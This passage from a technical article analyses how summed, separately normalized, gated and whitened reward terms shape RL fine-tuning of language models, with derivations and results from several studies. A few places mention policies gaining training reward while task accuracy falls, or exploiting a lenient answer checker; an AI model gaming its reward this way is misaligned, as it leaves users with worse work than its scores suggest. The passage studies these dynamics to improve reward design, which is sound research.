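| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures at both sizes, although the format gain in the larger model was only 0.6 points. Without the division, GRPO reached about the same correctness reward as GDPO during training, but its format reward never improved. Liu and colleagues conclude that omitting the division can make training unstable.

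The division doesn't change the relative shares of format and correctness within a group, so it must have helped by changing the relative influence of different groups or the size of the updates. One plausible explanation involves groups in which all four tool calls get the same correctness score. Only format varies in these groups, and the division makes a one-point difference in format count as much as a six-point difference in correctness does elsewhere. Without the division, groups with large differences in correctness dominate the batch. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

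It also didn't compare GDPO with GRPO at a higher format weight, so some of GDPO's gain may come from the greater effective weight it gives to format. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) made a similar comparison in image generation, with rewards for rendering text, for color and for PickScore, a measure of image preference. Raising PickScore's stated weight from 1 to 4, 7 and 10 improved PickScore but lowered the other two rewards. Normalizing the rewards separately at equal weights gave a better trade-off. *Multi-GRPO* varied only PickScore's weight, so another fixed combination might have done as well. But no fixed weights can reproduce GDPO in general, because GDPO's effective weights differ between groups.

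Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with reward terms for passing tests, staying within a length limit and avoiding errors. On four benchmarks, pass rates under GDPO and GRPO were within a percentage point of each other, but the share of overlong responses was 3 to 4 points lower under GDPO, and slightly fewer programs had errors. Their mathematics experiments with a length term showed that changing a stated weight can still have little effect under GDPO.

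### Other evidence on separate normalization

In a more controlled test, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026, *Two is better than one*) changed only whether they normalized before or after adding the two reward terms. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. One term rewards a response whose final answer agrees with those of other responses, and includes a small bonus for format. The other, called self-certainty, rewards confident predictions of each token.

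With separate normalization, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, peaked at 73.0 percent and was still 67.2 percent at step 280. When the terms were added before normalization, it peaked at 69.4 percent and fell to 46.5 percent. Each result comes from a single run. The agreement term had much lower variance than self-certainty, so adding first left it with little influence. That hurt accuracy in this case because training on self-certainty alone eventually reduced accuracy to zero.

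Joarder and colleagues also measured each term's gradient and found that, with the terms added first, self-certainty's was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement term's. They took these gradients with respect to token log-probabilities, where the two terms' gradients differ only through their advantages. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how much more self-certainty varied, and is only an approximate guide to how strongly each term moved the model's parameters.

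Two applied projects also report benefits from separate normalization. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for accuracy and for generating many tokens at once. They found that normalizing the rewards separately left fewer pairs of responses with nearly equal advantages and made training steadier. Chen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images and found that accuracy was 2 percent higher on average with GDPO than with GRPO.

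In a later comparison, GRPO matched or beat GDPO on held-out accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, also reports that none of its four GDPO variants beat a single total reward with the other terms gated by correctness. It attributes the failures to dilution of the correctness signal. The 16-response example shows that dilution is a risk, but one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the failures may have had other causes.

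### A proposed bound on the difference

Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, a theoretical paper on vision-language models, claim to limit how much performance a developer can lose by normalizing terms separately. Suppose one policy is the best for GRPO's objective on the total, and another is the best for the weighted sum of GRPO objectives on the separate terms. According to their theorem, the second policy falls short of the first on the total's objective by at most

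$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2G}\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l\left|\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_l)\right| + \frac{K-1}{G}\,\sigma_{\text{norm}}^2$$

where $K$ is the number of terms and $\sigma_{\text{norm}}^2$ measures how much the separately normalized advantages differ from GRPO's. The theorem assumes a smooth objective, unbiased gradient estimates with limited variance, a limit on nested tool calls, and scores between 0 and 1. The objective contains PPO's clipping, which violates the first assumption because the gradient jumps where clipping begins.

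The proof has a more serious problem. It sets out to bound the difference

$$\Delta_i = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} - \sum_k w_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\cdot\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

But $\sigma_k$ cancels in each term of the sum, which leaves GRPO's advantage, so $\Delta_i$ is always zero. The separate objective replaces the weight $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma_R$ in this expression with $w_k$, and the proof does not bound the effect of that change.

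The bound also can't hold in general, because it shrinks to zero as the group grows, while the two methods can disagree at any group size. Suppose a model has two possible responses. The first scores 1 on term one and 0 on term two, and the second scores 0 and 0.5. With weights of 1 and 1.5, the totals are 1 and 0.75, so GRPO makes the first response more likely. After separate normalization, the two terms are opposites, so the term with the larger weight determines the result, and the second response becomes more likely. The two methods disagree in every group that contains both responses.

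In simulations by Adams and colleagues, separate normalization reached 94 percent of the value of joint training when the terms were uncorrelated. This measurement is useful for the simulated task, but it doesn't make the theorem hold.

### PPO clipping

GRPO and GDPO both use PPO's clipping when they apply the advantages. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the response, let $z$ be the token's score vector, and let $\epsilon$ be the clipping threshold, often 0.2. The token's contribution to the update is

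$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and } \rho > 1+\epsilon, \text{ or } A < 0 \text{ and } \rho < 1-\epsilon \\ \rho A z = \rho z \sum_k w_k A_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where each $A_k$ already includes any normalization. If the token isn't clipped, its contribution splits exactly among the terms. If it is clipped, every term loses its contribution, including terms that would have moved the probability back toward its original value. The sign of the total advantage decides which case applies.

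Suppose a token has become 25 percent more likely since sampling, so $\rho = 1.25$. The table gives the multiplier on the token's score vector when the algorithm clips once using the total, and when it clips each term separately and adds the results.

| Correctness part | Format part | Total advantage | Clipping by the total | Clipping each term separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.375 |
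| +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.125 | −0.75 |

In the first row, the format term alone would make the token less likely, but the total is positive, so clipping discards both the format and correctness parts. In the second row, a stronger format penalty makes the total negative, so both parts count, even though the correctness part alone would have been clipped. A small change in one term can therefore determine whether another term contributes.

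Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every $\rho$ is still 1. Liu and colleagues' tool-calling configuration divides each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 128, so clipping could affect the last three of every four updates. Joarder and colleagues rely on the split being exact once the total has determined which tokens to clip. All terms then have the same $\rho$ and the same clipped tokens, so their measured contributions add up to the full clipped update, apart from the KL penalties.

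### Gradient-norm clipping

After averaging over the batch, many training programs limit the length of the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient for all parameters together and $c$ is the limit, the program uses

$$g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right) = \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)\sum_k w_k g_k$$

where $g_k$ is term $k$'s gradient. Every term shrinks by the same factor, so relative shares within the step stay the same. The factor depends on the length of the whole gradient, though, so a large gradient from one term reduces the effect of all the others on that step.

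For example, suppose a model has two parameters and gradients are clipped to a length of 1, the limit Joarder and colleagues used. If correctness contributes a gradient of (3, 0) and format contributes (0, 4), their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping the two gradients separately would give (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1), a longer step in a different direction.

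Gradient-norm clipping can also change the terms' relative shares over many steps. If the format reward usually produces a small gradient but occasionally a very large one, clipping mainly reduces those rare large contributions. It shrinks the correctness reward's contribution on the same steps but leaves it intact on the rest, so the format reward loses a larger fraction of its total.

### Adam

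Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient steps. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, its update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\delta} = \alpha\sum_k \frac{w_k m_k}{\sqrt{v}+\delta}$$

where $m_k$ is the running average of term $k$'s gradient and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is linear in the rewards, but the denominator isn't, because squaring a sum of gradients produces products of different terms. As in GRPO, all the terms share a divisor that depends on their total.

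Adam's step for a sum of rewards therefore differs from the sum of the steps it would take for each reward. On the first step, bias correction makes each parameter move by almost exactly $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Suppose correctness contributes a gradient of +0.9 to some parameter and format contributes −0.1. Training on the total moves the parameter by $+\alpha$. Training on correctness alone would move it by $+\alpha$ and training on format alone would move it by $-\alpha$, so the separate steps add up to zero.

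Adam also weakens the connection between a term's stated weight and its effect, by different amounts in different parts of the network. If only the format term affects a parameter, halving the format weight halves both $m$ and $\sqrt v$, and the parameter moves almost as far as before. If correctness also affects the parameter and has a much larger gradient, correctness determines the divisor $\sqrt v$, and halving the format weight roughly halves format's contribution. AdamW also pulls every parameter slightly toward zero, and this pull doesn't come from any reward term.

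A developer can still divide the step that training took. They compute each term's gradient with the same normalization, clipped tokens and gradient-norm factor as the full update. They then keep a separate running average of each term's gradient and divide it by Adam's shared $\sqrt v + \delta$. The parts add up to the actual step if the KL penalty and AdamW's weight decay are counted as separate parts. But unlike the parts of the exact policy gradient, they are not the steps that the terms would have produced alone, because the divisors and the choice of clipped tokens depend on the other terms.

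## What correlation between reward terms does

A reward term's average score can fall when its stated weight is positive, and rise when its weight is zero. Neither normalization nor clipping is needed for this. A term's score is a measurable property of responses, so the covariance formula for behaviors applies to it too. With $r_k$ in place of $f$, it becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_k] = \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R) = w_k\,\mathrm{Var}(r_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k)$$

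The first part is the term's effect on itself, and the sum is the effect of the other terms. Covariance is symmetric, so per unit of weight, term $j$ raises term $k$ as fast as term $k$ raises term $j$. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove the same first-order result for an update that maximizes total reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy.

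Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, half show their steps and half are short. Each of these properties is a pass-or-fail reward term with a variance of 0.25. Among correct answers, 70 percent show their steps and 30 percent are short; among wrong answers, the percentages are reversed. Correctness then has a covariance of +0.10 with showing steps and −0.10 with brevity. Suppose showing steps and brevity also have a covariance of −0.10.

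| Term | Stated weight | Effect of correctness | Effect of steps | Effect of brevity | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | +0.250 | 0 | −0.030 | +0.220 |
| Steps | 0 | +0.100 | 0 | −0.030 | +0.070 |
| Brevity | 0.3 | −0.100 | 0 | +0.075 | −0.025 |

Answers get longer even though the developer rewards short ones, and they show their steps more often even though nothing rewards that directly. Answers get shorter only when the weight on brevity is above 0.4.

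The total reward can't decrease under this formula, because the weighted sum of the terms' rates is $\mathrm{Var}(R)$, which is never negative. Whenever the total varies, at least one positively weighted term must rise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of a reward under the initial policy strongly correlated with how much training raised that reward. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did.

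### Evidence on one term's effect on another

Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500 problems with accuracy as the only reward. They also measured clarity, which requires a boxed answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". Averaged over three seeds, clarity rose from 0.03 to 0.89 without being rewarded. The accuracy check also requires a boxed answer, so part of the covariance between accuracy and clarity is built in. Training on clarity alone raised accuracy from 0.02 to about 0.42 early on, but accuracy later fell to 0.13.

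An experiment on IFEval, an instruction-following test, gives an example of a falling term. It put equal weights on constraint following, helpfulness and conciseness. The helpfulness score is a word count capped at 150 words, so it conflicts with conciseness. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while constraint following gained 0.19. The covariance of helpfulness with the total was negative on 42 percent of training prompts and close to zero on average. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.45 increased its final score from 0.72 to 0.95, as the $w_k\,\mathrm{Var}(r_k)$ part of the covariance would suggest.

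Other declines don't fit the formula. If a reward consists of two pass-or-fail terms with equal weights, neither can fall. Let $p$ and $q$ be their pass rates and $c$ the share of responses that pass both. The first term changes at the rate

$$p(1-p) + (c - pq) = p(1-p-q) + c$$

This can't be negative, because $c$ is at least zero and at least $p+q-1$. Yet when Lu and Jiang rewarded short Python programs equally for passing tests and for brevity, the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Correctness also dipped early in Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, where correctness and length had equal weights.

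Lu and Jiang explain the declines by saying that the formula describes only a single small step. That can't be the full explanation, because they measured the covariance throughout training, and many small increases should add up to a rise. In a network, the effects depend instead on inner products between the terms' gradients. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses these inner products to set weights during training, favoring terms whose gradients are large and help the other terms. Lu and Jiang found that the gradients of different terms mostly did not oppose each other in three models, so conflicting gradients don't readily explain the declines either. The optimizer, the size of the steps and differences between training and test problems remain possible causes.

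### Gated rewards

Designers often want to stop a model from making up for a failure on the main task with easy points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem in checklist-based rewards, where adding up the points means a response can fail an essential item and still score well on the easy ones. A gated reward prevents this by counting the easier term only if the main term passes a threshold.

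If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and $F$ is 1 for the right format, gating format on correctness gives the total

$$R = w_1 C + w_2\,C F$$

The right format is worth $w_2$ in a correct answer and nothing in a wrong one. A correct answer is worth $w_1 + w_2$ if it is well formatted and $w_1$ otherwise. Here are the four equally likely responses from the earlier example, with weights of 1 and 0.5:

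| Response | Total, ungated | Advantage, ungated | Total, gated | Advantage, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 1.5 | +0.75 | 1.5 | +0.875 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 1.0 | +0.25 | 1.0 | +0.375 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.625 |

Gating the format score on correctness raises the growth rate of correct answers from 0.25 to 0.3125 and halves the growth rate of good formatting from 0.125 to 0.0625, according to the covariance formula. Format and correctness are independent in this example, but the gated format score has a correlation of 0.58 with correctness because it is zero whenever the answer is wrong.

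The advantage of a product doesn't divide into a correctness part and a format part in only one way. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use the identity

$$CF - \mathbb{E}[CF] = C\,(F - \bar F) + \bar F\,(C - \bar C) - \mathrm{Cov}(C,F)$$

where bars denote averages. In the first part, the credit for format is proportional to correctness. Exchanging $C$ and $F$ gives an equally valid identity, however. For the first response in the table, format's part of the product's advantage is 0.5 in one version and 0.25 in the other. Treating $CF$ as a single term avoids the choice.

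Li and colleagues apply the idea to length. Their method multiplies the task reward by $1/(1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the response's length, $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a pass-or-fail task reward, this penalizes length only in successful responses. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.1 percent with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1 percent and 11,079 tokens for GRPO without a length term. Adding a length term to the reward, instead of multiplying the reward by a length factor, lowered the task reward at every weight they tried. With continuous rewards from a preference model, hard thresholds did worse than ordinary GRPO and made responses too short.

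Some projects make most of the reward conditional on correctness. In *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, a perfect response receives about 1.21 points, of which 0.86 depend on both reaching the right answer and matching the reference reasoning steps. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools, and rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgment, and too little when only the final judgment was rewarded.

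A gated reward provides almost no signal if the main term almost never succeeds. When format and correctness are independent, the gated reward's push on formatting is proportional to the success rate, so at 1 percent accuracy it is a hundredth of the ungated push. *What Broke & Why* reports that gating the behavioral rewards on correctness stopped a model from raising its reward by getting worse at the task. This worked because nearly correct answers earned partial credit, so enough attempts passed the gate. For harder tasks, the guide recommends supervised training first, more partial credit, or easier problems at the start.

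### What a weight should mean when terms are correlated

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the divisor that GRPO applies to all terms. It replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, so a term with large scores no longer dominates it. The relative weights of the terms stay the same. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it on seven reward terms solved 24.1 percent of test problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, compared with 15.8 percent for GRPO and 16.2 percent for GDPO. Some of the gain may come from no longer scaling each group to unit variance. With only one reward term, the new divisor is always 1, so the method only subtracts the mean.

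*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* changes the relative weights. The method, WAS-PO, first normalizes each term over the whole batch. Let $\hat A$ be the vector of normalized advantages, $w$ the vector of stated weights and $\Sigma$ the terms' correlation matrix. Multiplying $\hat A$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, a step called whitening, produces uncorrelated components that each stay as close as possible to one of the original terms. WAS-PO applies the stated weights to these components:

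$$w^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} \hat A = v^\top \hat A, \qquad v = \Sigma^{-1/2} w$$

The effective weight on a point of raw reward is $v_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the term's standard deviation in the batch.

Whether this is a correction depends on what a weight means, and the paper distinguishes three readings. If a weight is the value of one point of raw reward, adding the raw rewards is right, with no correction for correlation. If it applies only to the part of a term that the other terms don't share, whitening is right. WAS-PO is based on this second reading because, intuitively, a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length correlates with accuracy. On the third reading, which the paper doesn't pursue, a weight is the covariance between the weighted sum and the term, which requires using $\Sigma^{-1}w$ as the coefficients in the sum.

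The third reading matches the formula at the start of this section, because that covariance determines how fast a term's average rises. The next table compares the readings when the stated weights are 1 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, the correlation is 0.98, and the standard deviations are equal.

| What the weight describes | Weights on normalized accuracy and format | Covariance of the sum with accuracy and format |
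|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1.00 and 0.30 | 1.29 and 1.28 |
| Uncorrelated component | 2.94 and −2.01 | 0.96 and 0.87 |
| Covariance with the sum | 17.8 and −17.2 | 1.00 and 0.30 |

A term's average can therefore rise even when its weight is negative. In the second row, format still has a positive covariance with the sum because nearly every gain in accuracy comes with a gain in format.

### When whitening reverses a term

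For two terms with stated weights $a \ge b > 0$ and correlation $\rho$, the weights after whitening are

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} \pm \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

with a plus sign for the heavier term and a minus sign for the lighter one. The lighter term's weight is negative when $(a-b)^2(1+\rho) > (a+b)^2(1-\rho)$, which simplifies to

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

The threshold is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3, and 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5. With equal weights it is 1, so reversal can't happen. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the weighted sum becomes nearly proportional to the first term minus the second. The two terms then agree on almost every response, and whitening magnifies the few disagreements.

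The mathematics experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on GSM8K with three seeds. The accuracy and format rewards had stated weights of 1 and 0.3. A response earned the format reward only if its answer was correct and it contained either the phrase "The answer is:" or a boxed answer. Almost every correct answer had the right format at first, so the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98 at step 10, and the format reward's weight after whitening was about −2.01.

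| Average reward | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, WAS-PO | 0.666 | 0.277 | 0.132 |
| Format, GDPO | 0.675 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| Accuracy, WAS-PO | 0.675 | 0.697 | 0.806 |
| Accuracy, GDPO | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.863 |

The format reward had the same positive stated weight under both methods, but it rose under GDPO and collapsed under WAS-PO. Linear credit predicts this if the effective weight, rather than the stated one, determines what the policy learns. Among correct answers, those without the required format had the largest advantage. They were also easy to produce, because the scoring program accepted the last number in a response if it found no box. The share of correct answers with the right format fell from 99 percent to 40 and then 16 percent.

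The covariances help to explain how format's average could fall even though its covariance with the sum was positive at first. If the weights stay at 2.94 and −2.01, format's average starts to fall once the correlation drops below about 0.68. On a question the model always answers correctly, only format varies, so the negative weight lowers it immediately. As unformatted correct answers became more common, the batch correlation fell, reaching about 0.41 by step 50. WAS-PO's running estimate of the correlation lagged behind because it gives each new batch a weight of only 1 percent. Starting from 0.98, the estimate would need at least 58 steps to fall below the threshold, unless new batches had negative correlations.

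The effective weight on format probably became positive again later. At step 500 the batch correlation was about 0.19, which would give format a weight of about +0.2 if the estimate had reached that value. The three published steps don't show whether the format reward was still falling by then or had partly recovered. The experiment also has no run with batch-level normalization but no whitening, and no held-out accuracy scores. The average weighted reward over training was 1.050 for GRPO, 1.049 for GDPO and 0.821 for WAS-PO.

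### Tool calling without a collapse

The same model learned tool calling from the single-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark, with two, three or four reward terms. The weights were 1 for accuracy, 0.5 for format, 0.3 for length and 0.2 for structure, which checks for a function name and arguments. The other terms were zero unless accuracy was positive. Training lasted 500 steps, each with eight prompts and four responses per prompt. The training figures below are average weighted rewards, which are comparable only within a row. Held-out accuracy comes from 500 other prompts.

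| Terms | Seeds | Training reward: GRPO, GDPO, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO, GDPO, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.986, 0.985, 0.970 | 0.479, 0.474, 0.457 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.013, 1.089, 1.130 | 0.397, 0.446, 0.438 |
| 4 | 3 (2 for held-out accuracy) | 1.116, 1.257, 1.306 | 0.519, 0.516, 0.486 |

With three or four terms, WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO in every seed, but its held-out accuracy was no better. With two terms, it had a lower training reward than GDPO in every seed. GRPO had the highest held-out accuracy with two and four terms, but only by a small margin over GDPO. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* does not recommend WAS-PO for improving held-out accuracy.

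Whitening reversed some terms here too, giving them negative weights. Based on the average correlations over training, the weight on length was −0.15 with three reward terms. With four, the weights were −0.06 on length and −0.26 on structure. The estimated correlation between format and length sometimes reached 1.000, which could make the reversal far stronger, but no run collapsed.

The paper's explanation is that the policy had little room to lower the length reward. Among responses that passed the gate, this reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76. In the mathematics runs, by contrast, the model could give up the entire format reward without losing accuracy. A narrow range doesn't explain why structure held up, since the structure score could fall from 1 to 0.5 or 0. But leaving out needed arguments would also have lowered accuracy, so the model presumably couldn't reduce structure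 without losing accuracy reward. Structure averaged 0.863 under WAS-PO and 0.831 under GDPO, mainly because more responses passed the gate under WAS-PO.

The cause of the higher training reward is unclear because WAS-PO changes both the normalization and the weights. Whitening gives accuracy a larger share relative to format. GDPO may amplify tiny length differences in groups where every response passes the gate. Batch-level normalization also gives a signal to groups whose responses all score the same, while GDPO ignores those groups. A control without whitening could separate these effects, but the paper reports one only for two reward terms. On three shared seeds, that control scored 0.965, against 0.972 for WAS-PO and 0.986 for GDPO, which weakly suggests that batch-level normalization caused WAS-PO's shortfall relative to GDPO in that setting.

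## How each term's share changes over a training run

How an update is split among reward terms depends on the current policy. After each update the model samples different responses, which changes the average score, advantages and covariances for every term. A term that supplies most of one update may supply almost none of an update a hundred steps later, even if its weight in the summed reward stays the same.

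### The penalized habit over time

In the earlier example of a habit that appeared in 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, the first update made the habit slightly more common despite a penalty of 0.5. To see what happens next, we can solve the replicator equation, which Fabbricatore and Palyulin also derive for any number of actions. With fixed rewards, the probability of a response at time $t$ is

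$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{tR(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,e^{tR(x,y')}}$$

The table applies this formula to the four kinds of answer. The accuracy gap is the share of correct answers among those with the habit minus the share among those without it.

| Time | Correct answers | Answers with habit | Accuracy gap | Correctness part | Penalty part | Habit's rate of change |
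|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% | 0.60 | +0.150 | −0.125 | +0.025 |
| 1 | 67% | 51.7% | 0.51 | +0.128 | −0.125 | +0.003 |
| 2 | 81% | 49.7% | 0.32 | +0.080 | −0.125 | −0.045 |
| 4 | 95% | 33.6% | 0.06 | +0.014 | −0.112 | −0.097 |

The penalty part hardly changes, but the correctness part shrinks by a factor of ten as the accuracy gap between answers with and without the habit narrows. By time 4, more than 99 percent of answers with the habit are correct, as are 93 percent of those without it. The habit's frequency peaks just after time 1, when the accuracy gap falls to 0.5, the size of the penalty. It then declines toward zero, because a correct answer without the habit earns the most. Summed from time 0 to time 4, the correctness part is about +0.33 and the penalty part is about −0.49.

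In this model, any positive penalty eventually eliminates the habit, even if the first update makes it more common, but a weak penalty takes a long time. With a penalty of 0.05, the habit climbs to about 75 percent of answers near time 4 and doesn't fall below 50 percent until about time 28. A developer who stopped training at time 10 would find it in 71 percent of answers and might conclude that the penalty had failed.

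### Terms that stop contributing

Correctness lost its influence on the habit because nearly all answers had become correct. The same thing happens to any pass-or-fail term. If a share $q$ of responses pass, the term's covariance with a behavior $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_k) = (1-q)\left(\mathbb{E}[f] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{fail}]\right)$$

For a behavior that is either present or absent, the difference in parentheses is between −1 and 1. The rate at which the term changes the behavior's frequency, per unit of weight, is therefore at most the share of responses that fail. When 99 percent of responses pass, that limit is 0.01.

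As a term's pass rate nears 100 percent, its average contribution shrinks and fewer sampled groups receive any contribution from it. At a pass rate of 99 percent, only about 15 percent of groups of 16 contain a failure, and the term's advantage is zero in the others. GDPO slows the decline by normalizing each term separately, which enlarges the advantage of a rare failure. Without normalization, a term with a 99 percent pass rate has about 4 percent of the average squared advantage of a term with a 50 percent pass rate. Under GDPO, it has about 15 percent before the batch step.

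A saturated term contributes almost nothing to a typical update, but keeping it in the reward can still preserve the behavior it rewards. If training on the other terms starts to produce failures, the saturated term gives those failures a negative advantage again.

### Easy terms first

The ordinary gradient reinforces rare behaviors slowly, which also affects the order in which a model learns its reward terms. Suppose two pass-or-fail terms are independent and each depends on its own parameter. The easy term starts with a pass rate of 50 percent and has a weight of 0.25, while the hard term starts at 1 percent and has a weight of 1. After 53 units of training time, the easy term's pass rate is 90 percent and the hard term's is about 2 percent.

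Raising the easy term's weight to 1 would cut its learning time from 53 units to 13, but the policy still learns it first at either weight. The natural gradient reverses the order, with the hard term reaching 50 percent after 4.6 units and the easy term reaching 90 percent after 8.8. Learning the easy term first is therefore partly due to the algorithm, though sampling also puts rare successes at a disadvantage.

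*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar sequence for individual tokens. Probability first increases for high-reward tokens that the model already samples often. If the best tokens start out rare, they become likely only after the common ones have saturated.

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tracked five reward terms separately while training two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, to write Python. These models start from masked text and fill in the program over many steps. The first term checked whether a script could extract code from the response, and the second checked whether the code had valid syntax. The third used Pylint, a program that looks for likely errors and poor style without running the code. The fourth measured similarity to a reference solution, and the fifth was the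 share of tests passed.

The format and syntax rewards rose quickly and leveled off near their maximum, while the test reward stayed low and noisy. Adding terms raised the total reward, mainly through the easier terms, but the effect of adding them on performance differed between the two models. The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems on which all three sampled programs passed every test.

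| Reward terms | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9% | 3.6% |
| Format and tests | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Format, syntax and tests | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| All five | 9.9% | 11.1% |

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that easy terms can dominate the reward and draw training away from working code. But their curves show each term's reward, not its advantage, which is nearly zero once the term saturates. If the format term harmed DiffuCoder, it probably did so early. The Pylint and similarity scores are graded, so they could compete with the tests for longer.

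The comparison also used only one random seed. On HumanEval, an easier programming benchmark, DiffuCoder scored 65.2 percent when rewarded for format alone and 53.9 percent when rewarded for test results alone, which is another reason for caution.

A search agent trained with easy reward terms lost much of its accuracy. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The reward was a score for overlap with the correct answer plus a score for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. At step 500, the agent gave the exact answer to about 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9 percent. Training collapsed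 at step 1,302, and doubling the maximum response length only delayed collapse until step 1,416.

Verma also found that having several terms helped. A run rewarded only for overlap with the correct answer collapsed by about step 600, while a run with all five terms, the other four gated by correctness, did not collapse. The guide's explanation is that terms that measure different things don't all saturate at once, so some signal remains. That fits the algebra, but the runs had small budgets, and several of the tests that removed one term at a time never finished.

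### Accuracy and length in mathematics

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how weights affect an easy term and a hard one. They trained three models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems for 500 steps. One pass-or-fail term rewarded a correct answer, and the other rewarded responses of at most 4,000 tokens.

With the length and correctness rewards weighted equally, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. Correctness fell during the same period and then recovered, more fully under GDPO. After about 400 steps, the correctness reward under GRPO began to fall again and the longest responses grew sharply, while both continued to improve under GDPO.

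The order of learning doesn't by itself explain the early fall in correctness. Under the covariance formula, correctness can't fall when the reward is the sum of two equally weighted pass-or-fail terms. The same is true with GDPO's normalization, where correctness on each prompt changes at a rate proportional to $\sigma_C(1+\rho)$, which is never negative. Here $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of correctness and $\rho$ is its correlation with the length term. Shared parameters are a plausible cause of the fall, because an update that shortens reasoning on every problem can remove steps that some problems need.

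Liu and colleagues then tried to protect correctness in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.25. They repeated the sweep with a gated length term, which gave a reward only when the answer was correct. The table shows the share of responses over the limit on AIME 2024, the hardest of their five benchmarks. Before training, this share was 85.6 percent.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
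|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

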